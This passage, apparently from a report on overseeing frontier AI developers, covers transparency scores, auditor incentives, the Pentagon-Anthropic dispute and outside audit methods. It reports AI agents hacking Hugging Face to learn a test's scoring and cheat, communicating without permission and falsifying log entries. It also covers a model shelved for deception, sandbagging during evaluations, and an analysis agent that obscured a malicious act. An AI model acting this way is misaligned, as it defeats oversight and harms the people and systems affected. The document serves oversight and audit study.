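Anthropic is a poor sample of the industry, because a company that invites outsiders to read its private reports probably has less to hide than one that refuses. Surveys of many companies avoid this problem but cover each one in much less detail.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about how they build a model, what it can do and how people use it. Companies got one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators they satisfied. The average score was 40, compared with 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, each scored 14.

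The researchers had changed the indicators and added companies since 2024, so some of the fall comes from harder questions and a different sample. The middle of the ranking is more revealing, because all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, finished there. The researchers suggest that these companies disclose enough to avoid the embarrassment of a very low score but have no incentive to lead. This is roughly what one would expect if L rises steeply only near the bottom of the ranking.

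The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies' safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 graded eight companies on 35 indicators, on subjects from risk assessment to the treatment of whistleblowers. Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a C+. Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got grades in the D range. The institute chose the panel and the grades depend on the panel's judgement, so the companies' ranking is more informative than their letter grades.

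Published frameworks do no better. A 2025 study graded twelve of them and gave scores from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best feature of every rival's framework would still have reached only 52%, so the low scores are not limited to a few companies.

None of these exercises tests whether a company's statements are true, and a disclosure score doesn't measure how dangerous a company's model is. A company with a dangerous model could still score 95.

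### Missing arguments and movable thresholds

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, examined evaluation reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that the published results mostly did not support the conclusion that the models were not too dangerous. The companies often reported that a model scored well on tests of biological or hacking knowledge, then concluded that it was safe without explaining what score would have worried them. He also argued that they made too little effort to draw out their models' full abilities. This is one critic's reading of three companies rather than a scored survey, but anyone can check it against the reports.

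Companies also revise the rules by which they judge themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework letting it adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz concludes that the third version of Anthropic's policy is a plan of action and not a set of commitments, although it does create regular risk reports and points at which senior leaders can veto major advances. In its August report, Anthropic judged itself against its threshold for automated research and listed that threshold among those it had changed since its previous report.

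A revision can be an improvement, since early thresholds were often vague and a company should replace a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing. But a developer close to a threshold has an interest in where the new one is set, and outsiders can judge the revision only if the company publishes the old wording, the new wording and the test results it had at the time.

### When companies acted on bad results

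Self-assessment has also stopped a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's own standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

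The decision set OpenAI back, but perhaps not by much, since it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI also had unusually strong reasons for caution after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, because a second incident would have done it far more harm than the first. In the inequality, G was modest and both L and H were high. A flaw that took a year to fix, while rivals kept releasing models, would be a harder test of the company's standards.

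It is also hard to know how typical the decision was. A shelved model makes the news, but when a company releases a model despite a worrying result, it looks like any other release to outsiders.

Anthropic has published findings against its own interest. In the August report, it raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), it also disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the software that screens for dangerous uses, that it had not noticed at the time. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that much of what the company disclosed was voluntary. He was moderately reassured, assuming Anthropic had not silently left out the worst.

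That assumption is the weak point of any voluntary disclosure. An admission shows that a company will publish some bad news, but it can also make readers more likely to believe the rest of the report, including the parts nobody has checked.

### Doubts inside the companies

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. According to the article, both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

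OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

The story doesn't give a number for "many employees", and worried employees may be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the story is consistent with both companies' statements, and in one respect it reflects well on self-assessment, because the tests found problems, staff took them seriously and the models had not gone on sale.

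California requires companies to publish a transparency report when they release a model, so a company that holds a model back doesn't have to publish one, even if thousands of its staff and agents use the model every day. In November 2026, the public learned about the most worrying models from employees who spoke to a journalist.

### Incentives and immature measurement

Still, nobody could currently replace the companies' own testing. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and METR believed that the two Anthropic researchers it worked with most closely knew more than anyone else about measuring the speed-up. A developer's staff can test a model the evening it finishes training and test it again after a fix. They can also see everything, whereas Anthropic withheld a few items even from METR because it considered them too sensitive.

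If an honest outsider with the same access would have made the same mistake in assessing a company, the likely cause is immature measurement. METR's own estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and the company's best tests of automated research had become too easy to distinguish between strong models. In informal polls, staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, yet METR estimated that the company was progressing at about twice its old rate. An auditor would face all of these difficulties, and larger fines would not remove them.

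Other failures can be fixed without better measurement. A developer knows what data and how much compute it used to train a model, yet these are among the subjects on which companies disclosed least in the 2025 transparency index. Anthropic knew in August that it might have passed a factor of two, but left that out of the public version. In these cases the company had the information and chose how much to share, so incentives are the more likely explanation, even where it also had a legitimate secret to protect.

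Many cases involve both a technical limit and a conflict of interest. For example, a company may report in a system card that its model scored high on a biology test and still declare the model safe. Nobody has a reliable way to convert that score into a chance of disaster, but the company also benefits from leaving the conversion vague, because a number written down in advance could later stop a release. Better tests would reduce that vagueness only if someone required the company to commit to a number before it saw the result.

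## What concentration does to oversight

A regulator could require that number, and an auditor could check that the company kept to it. But there are only about five leading frontier developers, and anyone who checks them may need their money, staff, chips or goodwill.

### Auditors with five clients

An auditor that reports a serious problem may lose the client. Suppose it has n clients that pay equal fees, and an honest report has a chance q of driving the client away. By softening the report, the auditor protects an expected q/n of its income. It also takes a risk, because someone may find out. If the chance of that is e, and the auditor would then lose a share R of its income, softening the report pays when

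q / n > eR

Here is the result with invented figures of 30% for q, 10% for e and 50% for R:

| | Five clients | Fifty clients |
|---|---|---|
| One client's share of income | 20% | 2% |
| Expected loss from an honest report | 6% | 0.6% |
| Expected loss from a softened report | 5% | 5% |

The auditor breaks even with six clients. Other figures would move that point, but having fewer clients always makes softening more attractive.

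A big accounting firm that also audits hundreds of banks would lose little business if one AI developer left. A shortage of auditors also makes developers less likely to leave, because replacements are hard to find. But the shortage could make a new developer wait so long for an audit that it runs out of money. The opinion newsletter amuse on X compares this problem to a city where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months.

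The newsletter discusses the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress that would require licensed assessors only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Few companies are that large, so the assessors would have few clients by design. The sponsors seem aware of this, because the bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to review the assessors' capacity and independence every year.

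Even an unpaid evaluator such as METR depends on developers for access to models and records, and if one of five developers shuts it out, it loses a fifth of the industry it studies. METR still criticised Anthropic's report in public. This dependence is well documented, but its effect on what auditors conclude is not. A softened report is hard to detect from outside, so the lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

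### Expertise and hardware

Like METR, legislators rely partly on experts inside the industry. In November 2026, members of the US House of Representatives started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress. It will draw on members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). If a frontier model caused an incident, many of the best-informed people in industry would work for the model's developer or one of a few direct competitors.

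Public supercomputers are far smaller than the systems frontier developers use. They may be enough for ordinary tests, but an agency that wants to repeat a large experiment may have to ask the developer for access to its machines.

Concentration explains only part of this. Fifty small developers would probably also pay engineers more than a government does. But with only five developers, an official who hopes to move into industry later has very few possible employers, and so has more to lose by offending any one of them. The closest documented example is Anthropic's job offer to a METR staff member, which is weak evidence for a claim about officials in general.

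Governments can also build expertise when they need it for their own purposes. Before the Pentagon deploys a new version of Claude, it tests the model on prompts that mimic real tasks and compares its answers with those of earlier models and people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

That testing began because the Pentagon was a customer, a role that complicates a government's position. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove its usage restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for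 the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). One reason was that the company, judging from its own training and testing, did not believe that Claude was safe for either use.

On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The judge later noted that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it.

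Anthropic refused. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it. Yet Hegseth said that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his senior officials emailed Anthropic's chief executive about a new contract, saying "we are very close here". The judge cited news reports that the National Security Agency began using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos, in April.

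The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws, and the courts have split. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one designation as unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other, made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, by two votes to one. The majority held that the Act does not require proof of malice. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates to it. The majority also found that the breakdown of contract talks, not Anthropic's speech, had led to the designation.

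On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In early December the request was still pending and the second designation remained in force.

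The ruling could affect other developers. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model is hard to interpret and every developer trains its own, so the government could make a similar argument against any of Anthropic's competitors.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is strong evidence that a government and an AI developer can depend on and pressure each other at the same time. It is weaker evidence about safety regulation, because the Pentagon was acting as a buyer and the argument was over how it could use the model. The Pentagon's power also did not come from concentration, since competition among developers made it easier to punish Anthropic, whose self-assessment was more cautious than the Pentagon wanted. Hegseth told Anthropic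 that he had many other vendors to choose from, and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon around the time the talks failed.

Nvidia would be harder to replace. After its chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in November 2026, Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the board to reinstate him, and it did within eleven days. The same administration decides which chips Nvidia may sell to China. Lau and colleagues also recount a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a data-centre company and major Nvidia customer. Commerce Department agents investigated Megaspeed for months over suspected smuggling, until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them and the case went to the Justice Department. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and a transfer to prosecutors can mean officials are taking a case more seriously. Without the internal records, outsiders cannot tell whether Nvidia's importance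 affected how the case was handled.

### Lobbying and elections

A company with a fifth of a market gets roughly a fifth of the benefit from a favourable rule, so it has more reason to pay for lobbyists than a company with a fiftieth, which may wait for someone else to pay. A concentrated industry is therefore likely to be well organised in politics. AI companies are spending more on lobbying each year, and lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

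The figures below for the first half of 2026 come from PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026).

| Company | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $3.89 million | $2.15 million |
| Anthropic | $3.53 million | $2.11 million |
| OpenAI | $2.22 million | $1.53 million |

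The third-quarter column adds up to $5.79 million. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), gives about $7.5 million for the same companies and quarter, up 61% in a year. Infobae attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million that quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that eleven leading technology companies had spent $20 million in the first quarter, including $7.1 million by Meta, though Meta also lobbies on social media issues.

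These are small sums for the companies. Anthropic's lobbying bill for the third quarter would have paid for about 27 minutes of its computing.

Election spending was much larger. Public First, which Anthropic and its co-founder Dario Amodei helped fund, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 midterms to support stricter AI rules, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Leading the Future, whose backers include the investor Marc Andreessen, spent at least $54 million to support lighter rules. The two groups took opposite sides in a Democratic primary for Congress involving Alex Bores, the architect of New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, and he lost. Scott Wiener, who was behind California's AI law, won his seat with Public First's help. Elon Musk, whose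 company SpaceX owns a frontier developer, put more than $445 million into the elections, but he has many interests besides AI.

The spending is well documented, but its effect is not. Public First's budget contradicts an activist's claim to POGO that all the money opposed regulation. Large political spending also doesn't depend on a concentrated AI market, since the cryptocurrency industry's main group spent $166 million, more than the two AI groups combined.

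Companies can also gain from rules they appear to be accepting. The cost of a compliance department is largely fixed, so it is a heavier burden for a small developer. amuse on X argues that leading developers therefore have a reason to favour rules they can afford and their rivals can't. The argument is plausible, but a company's support for a bill doesn't show whether it is self-interested or sincere, because either kind of company would support the same bill.

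On 29 September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to regulate themselves through internal controls, board supervision and outside audits. This is a clearer example of how concentration affects rule-making, because six companies can settle such an agreement in one meeting and fifty could not. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", according to Infobae, but breaking a moral commitment carries no fine, and having one in place may make a binding law seem less urgent.

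### When one fault affects everyone

Suppose that a model has a 5% chance each year of developing a serious fault. If everyone uses the same model, there is a 5% chance each year that everyone is affected at once. If users are spread evenly over ten models whose faults are independent, there is a 40% chance that at least one model fails in a given year, but each failure affects only a tenth of users. The average number of people affected is the same in both cases, but sharing one model makes it much more likely that everyone is affected in the same year. It also means that a regulator who orders a faulty model offline cuts off every user instead of a tenth of them.

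Real models are less independent than that, because they run on similar chips in the same few companies' data centres. Frost and colleagues recommend that financial authorities monitor such system-wide dependencies. They also calculate that the largest AI firms made up 30 to 40% of US stock market value at the end of 2025, so a shutdown could hurt people who have never used the model. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in value in the days after Huang resigned, even though its chips still worked.

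The ban on Anthropic accidentally tested how quickly large users can give up a model. The government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, which had built Claude more deeply into its work, gave its departments 180 days to remove it, despite having just called Anthropic an unacceptable risk to national security. This is fairly good evidence that deep dependence delays a shutdown, but it comes from one customer, and a regulator would also have to consider hospitals and banks.

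Officials have been more willing to restrict new models. In June 2026 the US government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, PYMNTS reports. The restrictions also covered Mythos 5, and the government later lifted them, according to Kommersant's summary of Financial Times reporting. Few customers can have come to rely on either model before the restrictions began.

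### Cloud companies as enforcers

A government that can't watch every developer might ask the cloud companies to help. A cloud company knows who rents its chips, how many they rent and for how long. It could report very large training runs, check that developers have filed the required documents, or cut off a developer that ignores an order.

The training runs are big enough to notice. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second, and training might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, 30,000 chips would take a little over three months to reach 10^26 operations, the threshold in the California and New York laws.

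But the cloud companies have their own interests in the market. Amazon would lose money by cutting off Anthropic, but it might gain by being strict with a developer in which it owned no stake. Some developers also have no outside cloud company to report them. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI all belong to companies with their own data centres, and by Epoch AI's middle estimates, they together used 52% of the computing power of the five leading developers at the end of 2025.

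Cloud companies already run security tests on new Claude models before the Pentagon approves them, but in that case the customer wants the tests and can refuse the product. Export controls are a closer comparison because they require a supplier to police its buyers. Megaspeed kept buying Nvidia's chips while facing allegations that it had helped supply restricted ones to China. The Commerce Department didn't put Megaspeed on a trade blacklist until November 2026, and around then Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud companies would have to verify where their chips were. The allegations remain unproven. No cloud company has yet had to enforce a safety rule against a developer it partly owns, so there is a clear conflict of interest, but its effect on enforcement is untested.

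Cloud companies are better suited to reporting facts, such as chip counts, than to judging whether a partner's model is safe. A government can check a chip count against sales records and electricity use, but a safety judgment would need its own audit.

### What is easier with few developers

Concentration also helps regulators in some ways. When the Federal Trade Commission wanted to know about safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, it needed only two sets of subpoenas. An agency overseeing fifty developers would have to find them all, possibly after some had already published their model weights, and then learn fifty sets of internal records. If there are only five developers, the same inspectors can return to each one every few months and notice when it has changed a threshold.

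Large developers can pay for the teams that inspect them. If a team costs $20 million a year, Anthropic could cover its own with about 0.03% of its annualized revenue in late 2026. A developer with $100 million in sales would have to spend a fifth of its revenue, so a regulator overseeing many small developers would need either public money or much lighter inspections.

The advantages of concentration clearly outweigh the drawbacks for finding developers, measuring their computing power and getting inspectors in. But concentration probably does more harm than good for judging what the inspectors find, because the people qualified to do so depend on the same few companies for fees, access and jobs. The evidence for this is mostly about incentives. Much of the harm comes from who pays these people and who grants them access, which a government could change without breaking up any company.

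The effect on rule-making is the least certain. A handful of developers can organise easily, but in 2026 their money went to both sides.

How easily officials can stop a dangerous model depends mostly on when they act. Before release, concentration in the industry helps them, because there are few models to watch and a single order can hold a model back. Once millions of people and a defence ministry rely on the model, an order to withdraw it could take months to carry out. Officials therefore need good evidence about a model before its release, when usually only the developer has any.

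## How an outside audit works

An outside audit would let someone who does not profit from the release also examine that evidence. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described how such an audit could work, from the first contract to the checks that follow the report. No developer had gone through the whole process by then, though a few outside reviews had reached its lowest level.

Suppose the San Francisco company with the virus test brings in an auditor before its release. The company claims that its safeguards block at least 99% of requests for help making a dangerous virus, and that its staff followed its framework when they approved the release.

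### Fixing the claim and the scope

The auditor first makes the claims precise enough to test. The company has to say what counts as blocking a request, for instance whether a vague answer with one useful step is a failure. The auditor also needs a standard to judge against, which can come from the company's framework, the law or common industry practice. Ideally, the auditor writes down the questions, measurements and pass mark before anyone sees a result.

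A contract then sets the audit's scope, and a poorly chosen scope can undermine an otherwise careful audit. Brundage and colleagues warn against applying a true finding about one part of a company to the whole company. Even if the San Francisco company's public chatbot behaves well in the audit, the company may have given a government customer a version with fewer safeguards, or it may loosen a filter a week later. A user may split a dangerous request into harmless-looking pieces and send them in separate chats. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards.

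The 99% claim may still be true, but it covers only the public chatbot in one configuration. The auditor should state that limit and be free to widen the inquiry if something unexpected turns up. A full audit would also cover the company's decision-making and its computing hardware. Unexplained computing time may be a sign of a model the company did not disclose.

### Matching access to the claim

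What the auditor can test depends on what the company lets the auditor see.

| Access | What the auditor gets | A claim it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Answers to questions, as any customer would get | The product refuses dangerous requests |
| Model without safeguards | A version that tries to answer everything | Even if the safeguards fail, the model gives a novice little help |
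| Internal workings | The model's written reasoning, its internal activity, sometimes its weights | The model is not hiding abilities during tests |
| Training records | Logs, samples of training data, accounts of computing use | The test questions were not in the training data, and no other large model exists |
| Staff and governance papers | Release checklists, minutes, incident reports, interviews | Staff followed the framework before release |

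The public interface is enough for the company's first claim, at least to begin with, but the second needs papers and interviews.

An audit's reliability also depends on which version of the model the auditors test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, tested earlier versions for dangerous abilities. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that ARC did not have the final version, which was better at solving problems. To judge the released model reliably, ARC would have needed that version and the chance to train it further for specific tasks.

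Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators' access before a launch rarely lasted more than a few weeks and sometimes lasted only days. Developers also limited how many questions an evaluator could ask, or changed models during a test, which made the earlier results worthless. Axios heard similar complaints in July 2026, and one person it interviewed blamed the problems on companies granting access voluntarily.

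AI companies have secrets to protect, but other industries have found ways to share theirs with outsiders. When one company considers buying another, a small "clean team" often reads the confidential files in a closed digital or physical room, and its members stay out of decisions where the knowledge would give them an unfair advantage. Someone auditing an AI company could work the same way, on the company's premises or on a laptop the company monitors. The company could also divide the most sensitive material among several auditors so that no single auditor sees all of it.

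Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret. If the company sees the questions, it can train its next model on them, and a good score will then mean very little. A secure test environment can hide the questions from the company and the model's weights from the auditor. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software called PySyft that does this inside protected chips, though only with small models that were not in commercial use. For now, audits of large models mostly have to rely on the older methods of contracts, locked rooms and vetted people.

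### What 300 clean tests can show

The auditor now sends the chatbot 300 requests for help with a dangerous virus, and it blocks every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean tests in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, the auditor sets that chance at 5% and solves for p. When p is small, the answer is very close to

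p ≈ 3 / n

With 300 tests, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. If the safeguards failed more often than that, 300 tests without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. So the result barely supports the company's claim of 99%. A single failure would have raised the bound to about 1.6%, and the auditor would have needed more tests.

A 1% failure rate can still mean many failures. If the public sends a model 10 million requests a day and one in 10,000 is a dangerous request for help with a virus, the model receives 1,000 such requests a day, and up to 10 could get through. A determined person can also keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

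If a fault could occur in any conversation, such as deleting a user's files, an upper bound of 1% on its rate would allow up to 100,000 failures a day across 10 million daily uses. To lower that bound to one failure a day, the auditor would need to run 30 million tests without a failure.

The formula also holds only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. If the auditor wrote 10 requests and reworded each of them 30 times, the results may be little more informative than 10 tests, and the bound would then be about 26%. If all 300 requests were in English, but a tenth of real requests are in other languages and the safeguards miss half of those, the true failure rate is at least 5%, and more tests in English would never reveal it. Auditors therefore also need people who attack the model creatively, as hired hackers do when they test a bank's network.

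Worse, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, including by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. If the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, only 30 of the 300 provide evidence about ordinary use, and the bound rises to nearly 10%. If it recognises all of them, the auditor learns only how it behaves in tests. The auditor doesn't know which case applies. More realistic tests help, as does reading the model's reasoning or examining its internal activity, but these require much deeper access than the public interface provides.

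### Records, interviews and the report

To check the second claim, the auditor compares what the framework required with what staff did. Records might show that the safety team signed its approval two days after the release, or that someone ran the virus test on an older version. The auditor can also repeat a sample of the company's tests to see whether the results are the same. Interviews help with what nobody wrote down, such as whether engineers felt free to object, and are more useful when they include people from several departments.

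The company sees a draft before the auditor settles on an opinion. It can correct factual errors and supply missing evidence, but it should not be able to negotiate the conclusion. Brundage and colleagues suggest putting the company's objections and the auditor's replies in the audit record, and sending unresolved disputes to arbitration.

The report states what the auditor examined, what was left out and why, how much confidence the conclusions deserve, and what the company should fix. In this example, the opinion might be that the auditor found no failures in 300 English-language tests of the public chatbot, and that staff followed the framework for this release in every record sampled. This is a narrower claim than saying the model is safe.

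The company's board, and in some cases the regulator, would get the full report, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. Public readers of a redacted report, such as METR's report on Anthropic, can't check the reasoning or tell why a passage is missing, and other researchers can't repeat the work. The auditor can reduce these problems by stating publicly whether the summary is fair and whether the missing passages affected the conclusions.

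An audit also goes out of date, so the opinion should name the model version and safeguard settings it covers, and lapse when either changes significantly. An auditor might review the company's management once or twice a year and each major release when it happens, while software continuously checks for changes to filters.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor took on trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. Their cost estimates are very uncertain, and their dates reflect what they expected in January 2026.

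| Level | Typical length | Rough cost | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

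At AAL-1, a small team tests one system and reads a limited set of internal papers. The team can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures in the safeguards, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. It accepts most of what the company says without checking it. It would miss an ability that takes skill to elicit, a model the company did not mention, or a written procedure that nobody follows. For the San Francisco company, an AAL-1 audit could support the statement about 300 tests but would provide little support for the claim about the framework.

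The framework claim needs AAL-2. At this level, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. They repeat some internal tests, interview staff across the company and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. They can catch sloppy work, favourable results the company selected from a larger set, and staff who ignored the rules in the areas sampled. They still assume that those areas are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving them, so they could miss a long-running cover-up or a secret model. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic roughly matched AAL-2 in length and inside access, but covered a single question.

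AAL-3 auditors stay for years and can look anywhere, including at the model's internal workings and the company's records of its computing use. They could expect to find most concealment and any large undisclosed training run. But a company might still fool them by tampering with the monitoring equipment or conspiring with others to falsify the data it records.

AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Using methods borrowed from arms control, several independent teams inspect data centres at short notice, examine chips for tampering and offer rewards to whistleblowers. They could detect even fairly small hidden training runs, though an entirely new method of evasion might defeat them. AAL-4 could be used in an agreement between the United States and China in which neither side trusts the other's companies.

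Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers. That is realistic, but neither level is designed to catch a company that deliberately withholds a bad result. Accountants call this problem the expectations gap, because the public tends to think that a clean audit rules out fraud, while auditors promise much less. A law that requires "an audit" without specifying its depth may therefore lead to only a few weeks of testing and much more confidence than that testing justifies.

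### What METR found in the Hugging Face case

The investigation of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of these ideas, although it was not a full audit. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to find out whether its data was affected. The intruders turned out to be OpenAI's own agents. A company cannot tell an auditor about something it has not noticed, which is one reason auditors need to see raw records.

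On 29 July, OpenAI agreed to let in two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another non-profit. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what followed. The three had seven questions to answer: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what happened and in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test they were taking had encouraged them.

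The visit was meant to last two days. The first batch of evidence included about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps this left, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied almost 1,200 transcripts from a broader search. In total, they spent six days on site, spoke with nine researchers, and had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' written reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged. To check for gaps, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that sent it. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant traffic. Any auditor who relies on evidence chosen by the company should run a check like this.

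They found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents' main goal was to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it, and stealing the answers was secondary. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on public sale. The test had contributed, because 30 to 40% of its target programs could not be broken into the way the instructions required, which pushed agents to look for other ways to pass.

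Agents had deliberately falsified entries in at least 7% of the transcripts. The cases that the investigators saw were small and obvious experiments, and Greenblatt (2026) adds that the agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. But an auditor can no longer assume that an agent's log is accurate, even if the company has handed it over honestly.

There was much that the team could not check:

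- It could not run experiments on the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and locked it away, even from its own researchers.
- It examined almost nothing from before 7 July or after 13 July. By OpenAI's own account, agents had been communicating without permission since May, and they went on breaking into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its planned fixes were outside the agreement, as was the question of how training had produced such behaviour.

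OpenAI also asked the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings and suggest improvements. METR's team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify it.

Three people could not read more than a thousand very long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. The agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and one agent described a plainly malicious act in a way that hid how deceptive it was. Wijk and colleagues saw no clear case of the agents lying but could not rule it out. They also say that the work would have been impossible in the time without AI. Having another developer's model check the analysis would have been a sensible precaution.

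OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published version. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private report. According to the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement is very useful to readers, and every redacted audit could include one. But Wijk and colleagues admit that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, though they stand by their findings.

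Readers commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* complained that the team was too small and the scope too narrow. One wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that US air-crash investigators have. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice let the team come back for more data. Both have a point. The investigation provides strong evidence about what the agents did during one week in July, but none about whether OpenAI's repairs work, which is what a customer or regulator would most need to know.

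METR wants investigations like this to become routine. It has proposed that companies log all such incidents and that independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

### Who could do the work

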